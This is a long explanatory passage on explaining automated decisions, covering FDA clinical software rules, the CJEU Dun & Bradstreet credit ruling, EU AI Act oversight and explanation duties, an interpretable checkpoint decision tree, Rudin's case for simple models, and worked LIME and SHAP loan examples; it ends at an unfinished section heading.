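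In this criterion, the FDA uses "pattern" to mean multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, whereas in machine learning the word usually means a regularity that a model finds in data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A machine-learning model that uses only diagnoses and single test results can therefore qualify for the exemption, but a simple rule applied to five successive intervals between heartbeats cannot. The agency acknowledges that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum, and one of its examples of software that qualifies uses the average daily step count of a patient with lung disease.

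### A refused phone contract in Vienna

European law gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment.

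The company had told her that it weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and the score it sent her showed very good credit. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this account was untrue, because the assessment behind the refusal had been unfavourable.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not readily understand them. Dun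 & Bradstreet must explain clearly which of her data it used and how it reached the result. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one it showed her, it must also explain the difference.

The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Such a statement is short, and anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the data and running the model again. But it can leave out other changes that would also have altered the result. Suppose a company gives customers 40 points for five years at the same address, 30 for being over 30 and 30 for living in an area where most people pay their bills, and requires 60 to pass. A woman of 27 who moved to such an area two years ago gets 30 points. She would have passed if she had lived there for five years or if she were over 30. The company could truthfully tell her either,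 but if it were worried about a complaint of age discrimination, it would prefer to tell her about the address.

To catch this, somebody has to see more than the explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores the same formula had produced for the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not require that much disclosure. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore be able to check an explanation that the customer cannot. Austria's general rule against access that would reveal a trade secret is incompatible with this procedure.

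An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU set out what the company had to explain to her.

The GDPR right to an explanation applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The score would probably still count if an employee merely signed off on it. If the employee really weighed the case, it might not, and the customer could then lose the right to an explanation.

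### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act closes part of this gap. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made on the basis of a high-risk system's output. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial online guide, points out that this right applies even when a human was involved. People can ask what part the system played and what the decision was mainly based on. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. Under Article 13, the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, must supply instructions with the information that the deployer needs.

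Article 14 requires providers to supply the system in a way that lets the people who oversee it understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. The overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Holistic AI, which sells compliance assessments, reproduces the text in *Article 14*.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from the following dates:

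| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, the Act's high-risk rules will not apply, for example, to a credit model that a bank starts using in November 2027, unless the model's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Commission can also limit duties such as those in Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices and some other products where existing product law protects people equally well.

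The right in Article 86 formally exists today, but a customer who invoked it now might get very little. The European Union postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it keeps the general starting date, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives as 2 August 2026. However, it covers only decisions that use high-risk systems from Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems, read literally, also covers Article 86. For now, the customer would do better to rely on the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force.

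A patient whose doctor followed a diagnostic device's recommendation would also generally have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices usually count as high-risk because of product safety law instead.

### The doctor needs one explanation and the patient another

An explanation can work well for the professional who has to make a decision but fail the person affected by it, or the reverse. The FDA's independent-review criterion and Article 14 of the AI Act serve the professional, while the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and Article 86 of the Act serve the affected person, who may want to contest the decision.

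Suppose Frances Walter had received this explanation of nH Predict's estimate of 16.6 days: "If your file had shown that you need help to use the bathroom, the estimate would have been 24 days." (The 24 days is an invented figure.) She would have known at once that her file was wrong and had a ground for appeal. It might well satisfy the European court. It would not have been enough for the medical director, who also needed to know how accurate such forecasts are and whether they measure the need for care. It would also fall far short of what the FDA recommends for clinicians, because it leaves out the data, the tests and most of the inputs.

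The cancer program's full reports of clinical trials help the oncologist, but few patients could use them to challenge a treatment decision. Under the European ruling, a company could not meet its duty to a customer by sending her a lot of technical material, even if all of it was accurate.

An organisation that must answer to both people will therefore usually have to write two explanations, which is fine as long as they describe the same decision. Dun & Bradstreet's problem was that the customer seemed to have received an explanation of one assessment while the phone operator acted on another.

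### How the rules answer the four questions

| Rule | Can the accountable person judge the recommendation? | Notice an error? | Give reasons afterwards? | Refuse in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Yes, given time to read | Partly, through flagged data and untested groups | Yes, by citing the evidence | Partly, since the software may not direct her judgement |
| Dun & Bradstreet ruling | No, the explanation goes to the customer | Only if the customer reports one | Yes, the company must explain what it applied | Not covered, though the customer may contest |
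| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, on paper | Partly, through monitoring and awareness of bias | Only indirectly | Yes, as far as the system's design allows |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, the explanation comes later | Only if the affected person reports one | Yes, the deployer must explain | Not covered |

The rules are most useful for testing whether a recommendation comes with reasons, but they can't be used to distinguish a reason from a citation. For example, a doctor can copy a trial's citation from the screen into her notes without opening the trial.

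These tests do worst at protecting a reviewer's ability to refuse a recommendation, because they mostly regulate the product or the explanation, not the workplace. A case manager with a 1% target could have an override button and a full account of the model's limits, and still lose her job for using them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly criticizes Article 14, arguing that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a warning appears in the manual, but it is much harder to show that a reviewer was unaware of her own bias when she made a particular decision.

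The experiment on job applications by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues suggests that awareness still helps. But the Omnibus has also weakened the Act's duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and the European Union says explicitly that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### Faithfulness, calibration and proof that people catch errors

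Only the Dun & Bradstreet ruling clearly requires a faithful explanation. Its words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account of a different calculation, which the Vienna court suspected CK had received.

One of the FDA's failing examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and told doctors so. It fails partly because they did not adequately disclose the inputs or say how the cases were distributed across sites and patient groups, and partly because the doctor cannot find out which key variables influenced a recommendation. The makers could list those variables using a post-hoc explanation method, but some of these methods misdescribe the model, and the guidance sets no test for whether the list is right. This matters less for the cancer program, because the doctor can read the trials even if the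 explanation of the ranking is slightly wrong.

None of the rules requires calibrated confidence. This omission matters because some software that the FDA does not actively regulate outputs only a probability, such as a patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant. If the software shows 10% for a group of patients of whom 20% die, the surgeon and patient will be planning with the wrong number, even if they understand the inputs. A careful reader might spot the error in the recommended summary of clinical studies, but the guidance never mentions calibration. In Europe, Holistic AI's *EU AI Act human oversight* suggests that a reviewer would look for a confidence indication as evidence that a system counters automation bias. This is a vendor's advice, not the wording of Article 14, and the indication need not be calibrated.

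The rules also require little evidence that users catch errors. The FDA notes only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases" to see whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. Article 14 lists what a system must enable people to do but sets no measure of how often they succeed. Both approaches assume that people with the right information and enough time will reject bad advice, but experiments have rarely found that explanations help people do this.

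A maker could test the assumption before release by giving 50 doctors the records of 20 patients, making the software's recommendation wrong for five patients, and showing the explanation to only half of the doctors. If those doctors caught no more of the wrong recommendations than the others, the explanation would have failed at its main purpose. The software could still qualify for the FDA's exemption, which does not require this test.

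## A decision tree for soldiers at checkpoints, and what simple models cost in accuracy

People can follow a short decision tree, which is more than the FDA's exemption or the AI Act requires of a model that makes recommendations. Researchers have proposed such a tree for soldiers who face an oncoming vehicle at a checkpoint, in a convoy or on patrol. These soldiers may have only a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a civilian or a suicide attacker.

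In Afghanistan, NATO gave its soldiers a sequence of steps called the escalation of force. They were to shout, show their weapons, fire a warning shot, fire at the vehicle's grille or tyres, and finally destroy the vehicle or kill the people in it. Soldiers were supposed to go through the steps gradually if there was time, but the guidelines did not cover how to recognise a threat or when to move up a step.

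In *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, Keller and Katsikopoulos examined what soldiers did with this guidance, using 1,087 incident reports from 2004 to 2009 that WikiLeaks published. Two people coded each report and agreed on 86.2% in the first round. After discussion, they dropped the 27 reports on which they still disagreed, leaving 1,060. In 1,053 of these incidents, the people in the vehicle were not hostile, and soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The other seven were suicide attacks, all of which succeeded.

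The soldiers had in effect relied on a single cue, whether the vehicle complied by slowing down, stopping or moving out of the way. When it didn't, they moved up a step in 1,020 incidents, repeated a step in 29 and stopped escalating in four. They always stopped escalating as soon as a vehicle complied.

| Highest step the soldiers used | Incidents | Civilians injured or killed |
|---|---|---|
| Showing weapons, flares or dazzling lasers | 124 | 2 |
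| Warning shot | 733 | 33 |
| Shot at the grille or tyres | 103 | 34 |
| Shots to destroy the vehicle or kill | 93 | 135 |

Compliance is a sensible factor to consider, because a car that slows down gives the soldier more time, and stopping traffic is often the purpose of the checkpoint. But a driver who hasn't noticed the signal also fails to comply, and an attacker can slow down until he is close enough to attack.

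### Three questions about an oncoming car

Keller and Katsikopoulos built their tree from military literature and from interviews with German instructors and soldiers with combat experience. They finished it before they obtained the incident reports. It has three questions:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If yes, treat it as civilian. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does the vehicle comply with the soldier's signals? If no, treat it as hostile. If yes, go to question 3.
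3. Is there any further sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence warning? If yes, treat it as hostile. If no, treat it as civilian.

The experts agreed that the number of people in the car was by far the strongest cue. Suicide attackers are valuable to the group that sends them, so putting two in one car would waste one. Many civilians also drive alone, so the tree needs the other two questions. Since most cars in the reports carried several people, the first question was enough to decide 84% of the cases.

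In one of the reports, a white Toyota Corolla with two people in it approached a patrol too fast and ignored several warnings. The soldiers had heard that a suicide attacker might be driving a Corolla in the area. They fired and wounded both people, one of them a child. With the tree, the soldiers would have counted two people and treated the car as civilian, without reaching the question about intelligence warnings. That would have been correct here, but they would also have treated the car as civilian if the driver had been a suicide attacker with a passenger.

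A soldier can check each answer by looking at the car, and can later write down the path that led to the decision. Keller and Katsikopoulos contrast this with an American proposal, the threat assessment process, which lists many cues without specifying how to combine them. They worry that soldiers could base the decision on compliance alone and then claim to have followed the process after almost any shooting. The third question in their own tree has some of the same weakness, because "any further sign" is vague enough to justify many decisions afterwards.

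### From 204 casualties to 78

The researchers had not fitted the tree to the reports, so the reports were a fair test of how it would have classified the 1,053 harmless vehicles.

| Type of vehicle | Vehicles | Civilians the soldiers hurt or killed | Civilians the tree would class as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one person | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| One person, did not comply | 74 | 10 | 74 |
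| One person, complied, no other sign of threat | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| One person, complied, other sign of threat | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1,053 | 204 | 78 |

They conclude that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties by more than 60%, from 204 to 78. Nearly all the reduction comes from cars carrying several people. Lone drivers who fail to stop would be worse off, since the soldiers hurt or killed 10 of the 74 and the tree marks them all as hostile.

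The figure of 78 counts one casualty for every driver the tree marks as hostile, which is too pessimistic because soldiers do not hit everyone they class as hostile. It also counts no casualties among anybody else, which is too optimistic. Soldiers would still have to stop the 975 vehicles the tree clears, and Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest going no further than a warning shot for those. There were 33 casualties in the 733 incidents that ended with a warning shot. At the same rate, the 975 vehicles would add about 44 casualties, for a total of 122, which is still 40% fewer than 204.

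The result also depends on when the soldier asks the second question. Soldiers responded to a failure to comply in all 1,053 incidents (1,020 + 29 + 4), so every driver apparently failed to comply at some point. Yet the table lists 89 of the 163 lone drivers as compliant, presumably because they stopped later. A soldier who asked the question straight after the first signal might have classed all 163 as hostile.

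Soldiers wrote these reports only when they had gone beyond the first signal. The reports therefore omit any lone driver who stopped at once but whose car matched a vague intelligence warning. The tree would class such a driver as hostile, so it could cause casualties that the estimate cannot include.

The evidence on attackers is much thinner. The seven attack reports describe the damage but record none of the tree's cues, except that each mentions a single dead attacker. Keller and Katsikopoulos think the tree would probably have made soldiers safer, but they can't say how many of the seven attacks it would have caught. Seven attacks are also little evidence for a rule that clears every car with a passenger. Even if one attack in four involved a passenger, there would be a 13% chance that all seven involved a lone attacker.

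### Whether anyone tried it in the field

Keller and Katsikopoulos presented the tree to colonels and senior military psychologists and, at their invitation, wrote a best-practice report for the German armed forces. They describe no field trial. They note that soldiers might need telescopic sights or infrared equipment to count the people in a car, which would matter a great deal at night.

A companion paper, *Tying up loose ends* (Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel, 2014), demonstrates a method for designing such aids, using a slightly different tree with speed in place of compliance. It states that it does not recommend a particular tree for checkpoints and that practitioners should verify ease of use and performance in the field. The researchers simulated 200,000 approaching vehicles using estimates from interviews with German instructors, who had served in Kosovo but not in Afghanistan.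 The instructors' answers imply that about one vehicle in 50 carried a suicide attacker, which seems far too high given that the Afghan reports contain only seven attacks in six years and leave out most harmless traffic.

The simulation is more useful for showing that a correct classification doesn't always lead to a good outcome. In the researchers' figures, a shot at the engine or tyres fails to stop an attacker 71% of the time, and a shot to kill fails 28% of the time. A soldier who correctly identifies an attacker and has time for both shots still fails to stop the attacker about 20% of the time (0.71 × 0.28). A test that counts every correctly classified attacker as stopped therefore overstates how well the tree works.

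### How a program learns a tree from data

Keller and Katsikopoulos had to rely on experts because the reports contained too few attacks to learn from. A program trained only on the 1,053 harmless vehicles would have produced a tree that never predicts an attack. If they had added the seven attacks, with the number of occupants as the only recorded cue, the program would have classified every lone driver as an attacker.

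With enough examples of both kinds, a program can build the tree itself. Suppose the camp with the duty officer has records of 100 vehicles that approached at night, 20 of them hostile. The program tries out every available question and checks how well each one separates the hostile vehicles from the others. A common measure of how mixed a group is, called *entropy*, is

H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

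where m is the share of hostile vehicles in the group. It is 0 if all the vehicles are of one kind and 1 if they are split evenly. For the 100 vehicles together, m is 0.2 and the entropy is 0.72.

Suppose 18 of the 30 vehicles off the supply road were hostile, and two of the 70 on it. The entropies of the two groups are 0.97 and 0.19, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.42. Now suppose 14 of the 50 vehicles travelling faster than 50 kilometres an hour were hostile, and six of the 50 slower ones. The weighted average for this question is 0.69, only slightly below the entropy of 0.72 for all 100 vehicles before any question. The program therefore puts the question about the road first, then repeats the procedure within each of the two groups.

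If nothing stopped it, the program could continue until every group contained vehicles of only one kind. The tree would then fit its 100 examples perfectly, but many of the later questions would reflect accidents in the data. Engineers therefore limit the depth of the tree, which is the number of questions in a row. A tree with a depth of 3 has at most eight end points, called *leaves*, while one with a depth of 10 can have 1,024. Engineers can also grow a large tree and cut back branches that add little. Rudin writes the goal as making this sum as small as possible:

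share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the tree

Size can mean the number of leaves, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

This procedure is called *greedy* because it picks the best question at each point without looking ahead. It can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a vehicle with a convoy beacon is suspicious when no convoy is due, and a vehicle without one is suspicious when a convoy is due. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the beacon nor the schedule alone helps separate suspicious vehicles from the rest, so a greedy program would rate both as useless first questions.

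The alternative is to search for the best small tree overall. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that does this for rule lists, which are decision trees in the form of "if, else if, else". Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program eliminates large numbers of them at once. Suppose each list's score is its error rate plus 0.005 for each rule, and lower is better. If the best list so far has three rules and an error of 34%, its score is 0.355. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of all the examples, that list will score at least 0.36 whatever rules follow, so the program can discard every list that begins with those two rules.

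When the search finishes, the program has proved that no other list made from the same candidate rules has a better total on the training data. The proof doesn't cover new cases, and the extra computation often makes little difference. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) compared exact and greedy methods for trees that can pass some cases to another model. The methods' average results over 15 datasets differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Exact search did better on problems like the beacon and the schedule, but it ran out of memory on the two largest datasets.

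### Why small leaves give unreliable confidence scores

A learned tree can also give a confidence score, usually the share of training examples in the leaf that had the predicted outcome. In the example, a tree that stopped after the question about the road would mark an off-road vehicle as hostile with 60% confidence, because 18 of the 30 earlier off-road vehicles were hostile. The officer can look up those 30 cases, but she could not do the same for the black-box model's 87%.

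The score becomes unreliable when few examples reach the leaf. Suppose a further question leads to a leaf with four past vehicles, all hostile, so the score is 100%. If the true share of hostile vehicles were 75%, all four would still be hostile 32% of the time by chance. With 400 examples in the leaf, the observed share would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true one.

Programs that build trees make this worse because they search for questions that produce unmixed groups, and so tend to select groups that are unmixed only by chance. If a program looked at ten separate groups of four vehicles, each with a true hostile share of 75%, there would be a 98% chance that at least one group contained only hostile vehicles. The program would favour that group, and the officer would see "100%" beside a recommendation that is wrong one time in four.

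Engineers can set a minimum number of examples per leaf, or recalculate the shares on cases they did not use to build the tree. The screen could also show the count, since soldiers are more likely to doubt "4 of 4" than "100%". Even with these changes, everyone in a leaf receives the same score, so two lone drivers who don't stop are scored the same even if one is waving a white cloth out of the window.

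### Rudin's case for simple models, and the recidivism rule list

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She considers it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. Her claim is about data in columns with a clear meaning, such as age or number of earlier arrests, where she finds that simple and complex models often do equally well.

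Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about the data. After the team corrected these, the most accurate models were simple ones.

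She also has a more general reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. If the set of such models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory, and it does not guarantee that anyone can find the simple model.

Her best-known example sets COMPAS against a rule list for predicting whether a person will face a new charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues, who include Rudin, learned the list from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

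- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. The list was right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%, a difference well within chance for a dataset of 6,907 people. The two also had similar gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants, so making the model readable did not make it fairer.

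For a woman of 45 with four earlier offences, the third rule applies and the list predicts a new charge. Her lawyer can see that the rule would still apply if all four offences were 20 years old, and can tell the judge why that matters. Like COMPAS, the list leaves out how serious the current crime is, but anyone who reads the list can see that.

Simpler models also reduce clerical errors. Rudin calculates that if staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires contain at least one mistake. If staff had to enter only age, sex and number of offences, the share would be about 3%.

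These are good reasons to prefer the list to COMPAS, but the comparison is limited evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes that people could follow its calculation if the company published it. So the example mainly shows that the courts gained nothing measurable from the secrecy. The standard is also low, since a program that always predicted "no" would have been right for about 54% of the people in the data, those who faced no new charge.

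### The best objections

A readable rule can still be arbitrary. Angelino and colleagues ran their program on ten overlapping portions of the data. Seven runs produced lists similar to one that gives "yes" for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences. The other three produced lists similar to one that extends this rule to age 25. A man of 24 with two earlier offences would therefore get "no" from most of the lists and "yes" from the others, although their accuracy is about the same. The court could tell him exactly which rule applied to him, but it could not give him a good reason for drawing the line at 25 instead of 22. Angelino and colleagues warn that the lists predict without identifying causes and do not account for the different harms of the two kinds of error.

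People can also game a rule that they can read. Rudin replies that this usually indicates a badly designed measure. In her example, the way to improve a well-designed credit score is to become more creditworthy. That reply fails at the checkpoint, where an attacker who brings a passenger looks harmless without becoming any less dangerous. Keller and Katsikopoulos accept that this could happen and say the tree could then be adapted, but the army would probably learn of the new tactic from a successful attack. A secret tree would be harder to game, though thousands of soldiers would have to know it.

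Rudin concedes that simple models also take more work to build and earn less money. Experts have to define what counts as interpretable in their field, and many organisations have nobody trained to do it. A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to sell three rules that anyone can copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public. She also proposes that the law ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

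The weaker proposal deserves more attention because it would replace a general argument with a measurement. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) claims that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, they can't know what they would lose by using one. Rudin says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needs a black box. She bases this on long experience in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, but it is still one researcher's experience.

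### What a simple model costs in accuracy

Keller and Katsikopoulos report an earlier comparison of standard models with simple trees of the kind they designed for the checkpoint, using 30 datasets, 11 of them medical. When trained on 85% of the data, the best standard model was right in 82% of new cases and the best simple tree in 78%. With only 15% of the data for training, the figures were 76% and 75%.

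The gap shrinks with few examples because a complex model has more numbers to estimate, and it fits some of them to chance patterns in the data. This causes errors on new cases. A tree with three questions is less prone to this problem, which makes simple trees attractive for rare events and for new situations with little data so far.

The standard models in this comparison were logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and ordinary decision trees, which can be quite readable themselves. The four points are the accuracy lost by moving from these models to an even simpler tree. The comparison does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by giving up a modern black box.

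Newer work uses a tougher opponent. XGBoost is a widely used program that adds up the outputs of a large number of small trees, so a person can read any one of them but not the total. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, compared it with single trees and with a combination of trees and XGBoost. These are five of the 17 datasets for which they list the accuracy:

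| Dataset | Single tree | Trees that pass on at most 25% of cases | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll on healthy ageing | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Home equity credit | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| RL (the largest gap) | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

The credit data come from a 2018 competition that asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin cites the competition because an interpretable model did just as well, and the newer figures are consistent with that. But single trees are clearly less accurate on some of the other datasets. For spam, a difference of 2.8 points means the tree makes about 60% more errors. Rudin also co-wrote this paper, which states that a gap remains for some kinds of data.

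According to Heile and colleagues, simple trees match the accuracy of black boxes mainly where outcomes are noisy, meaning that similar cases often turn out differently. Predicting new criminal charges at 66% accuracy fits this description. A buyer may therefore find that the simple model loses no accuracy in the areas where no model predicts very well and the accountable person has the most reason to disagree with the predictions.

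### Passing the hard cases to a black box

Some leaves of the trees in the middle column contain a prediction, and others contain the instruction to *defer*, which means passing the case on. Heile and colleagues arrange several such trees in a row. A case that the first tree defers goes to the second, and a case that the last tree defers goes to XGBoost.

Schwartz and colleagues give a simple rule for deciding which leaves of the tree should defer to the black box. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf, and the tree gets 30 of them wrong while the black box gets 10 wrong. The designer sets a penalty, measured in errors, for each deferred case, because a person will not be able to follow how it was decided. If the penalty is 0.05, deferring counts as 10 + 100 × 0.05 = 15 errors, which is fewer than 30, so the leaf defers. If the penalty is 0.25, deferring counts as 35 errors, so the tree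 keeps the cases. The penalty determines how much accuracy an organisation will give up for decisions its staff can follow, so somebody senior should set it and sign for it.

Heile and colleagues' trees came within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets when they passed on about 40% of cases, and on many datasets they needed to pass on far fewer. This is considerably better than having to choose between one readable tree and none. The cases that the trees answer also need no post-hoc explanation, whereas a tree trained to imitate a black box could provide only that.

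The instruction to defer also serves as a warning to the accountable person, who can see which answers led to it. But the cases that reach the black box are the difficult ones. Heile and colleagues found that its error rate on them can be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the cases it doesn't defer. A system could therefore be 95% accurate overall and still be wrong very often when it gives no readable reason. An organisation using such a system should report the two error rates separately and give staff more time for the deferred cases. It could also send those cases to a person who decides without a recommendation, if that person does better on them than the black box.

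### Images and free text

Decision trees work well when each column of data means something by itself. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and knowing whether pixel 4,012 is darker than 90 doesn't help it tell whether the picture shows a lorry. That pixel's brightness can change if the lorry moves slightly to the left. Neural networks combine neighbouring pixels into edges, shapes and objects, and Rudin accepts that they perform much better on images.

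Free text poses a similar problem. A tree that counts particular words can often catch spam. But a tree that checks whether a nurse's note contains the word "pain" would treat "no pain" and "severe pain" alike. It could check for pairs of words instead, but it would soon need more questions than anyone could follow.

Rudin describes an alternative to black boxes for images, a neural network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of the photographs it was trained on. For a bird, it might find that the head resembles the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat resembles that of another. It then adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons it displays are part of its computation. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on, though harder to train. A person can check whether the two heads look alike, but not how the network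 measured their similarity.

Another approach is to use a neural network to describe the image and a tree to make the decision. Schwartz and colleagues tried this with photographs of 200 species of birds. A network first checked each photograph for 112 features that people can recognise. A tree with up to eight questions in a row then used these features to name the species or defer to a second network, which worked directly from the photograph. The tree named the species in 57% of cases. Overall, the system was as accurate as one with a small neural network, with about 60,000 adjustable numbers, in place of the tree.

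The same design could help at a checkpoint, where a camera might count the people in a car and a tree might use the count. The network that counts them would still be a black box, but a soldier with a clear view through the windscreen could correct the count. This kind of check is possible only when the tree answers. For the 43% of bird photographs that the tree deferred, the user received a species name without a path through the tree to explain it.

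## Explaining a black-box model after the fact

Unlike a decision tree, a black-box model has no path that people can read to see how it decided a case. An organisation can only run a second program to infer from the model's behaviour what mattered in the decision.

For example, a woman asks a bank for a €10,000 car loan. She earns €3,500 a month and already owes €20,000. The bank's model gives her an approval chance of 0.20, and the bank refuses anything below 0.50. A loan officer signs the refusal letter and has to explain the decision if she complains. He may overrule the model if he has a good reason.

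To make the methods easy to check by hand, suppose that income and debt are the model's only inputs. A typical applicant earns €2,500 and owes €5,000. The model gives these approval chances:

| | Debt of €5,000 (typical) | Debt of €20,000 (hers) |
|---|---|---|
| **Income of €2,500 (typical)** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Income of €3,500 (hers)** | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The higher income helps an applicant with little debt and hurts one with a lot. A model could learn this odd-looking pattern if past borrowers with high income and high debt often failed to repay. A real model may have dozens of inputs, so nobody could print the whole table and spot the pattern.

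### LIME: a simple model of the cases around hers

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model that only has to imitate the black box for applications similar to hers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. For the loan, the program would:

1. Make altered copies of her application by switching some of her details to typical values.
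2. Run the black box on each copy and record the approval chance.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from her application.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a sum with one number for each of a few inputs.
5. Show those numbers as the explanation.

In step 4, the program looks for the simple model that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over all copies of: weight × (black box's output − simple model's output)²

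With two inputs, only four versions of the application exist. Say her own has a weight of 1, the two versions with one change have ½ each, and the typical applicant has ¼. The best simple model is then

approval chance ≈ 0.63 − 0.10 (if the income is hers) − 0.30 (if the debt is hers)

This gives 0.23 for her, close to the black box's 0.20, but 0.63 for the typical applicant, which is much too high. LIME allows this error because Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to be faithful only near the case being explained. The officer therefore can't reuse this applicant's explanation for the next customer.

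LIME can be very good at exposing a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether a message came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. The program was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A loan officer would likewise notice a problem if the explanation of a refusal gave the most weight to the application's reference number.

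Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if the black box behaves very irregularly near the case, there may be no faithful simple model. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing the user the result. A bank could at least print "0.23 instead of 0.20" beside the explanation.

### SHAP: dividing 0.30 between income and debt

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In this case the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap of −0.30 between the typical applicant's 0.50 and her 0.20. The method starts from the typical applicant, switches one detail at a time to hers, and notes how far each switch moves the approval chance. Since the result depends on the order of the switches, SHAP takes the average over all orders:

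| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The two values add up to −0.30. For a model with n inputs, the value of input j is

φ(j) = sum over all sets S of the other inputs of: |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

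where v(S) is the approval chance when only the inputs in S have her values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list the properties that make this division attractive. For example, the values always add up to the whole gap, and two inputs that contribute equally receive equal values. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets of inputs, so in practice programs often estimate the values from a sample.

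### What the loan officer could wrongly conclude

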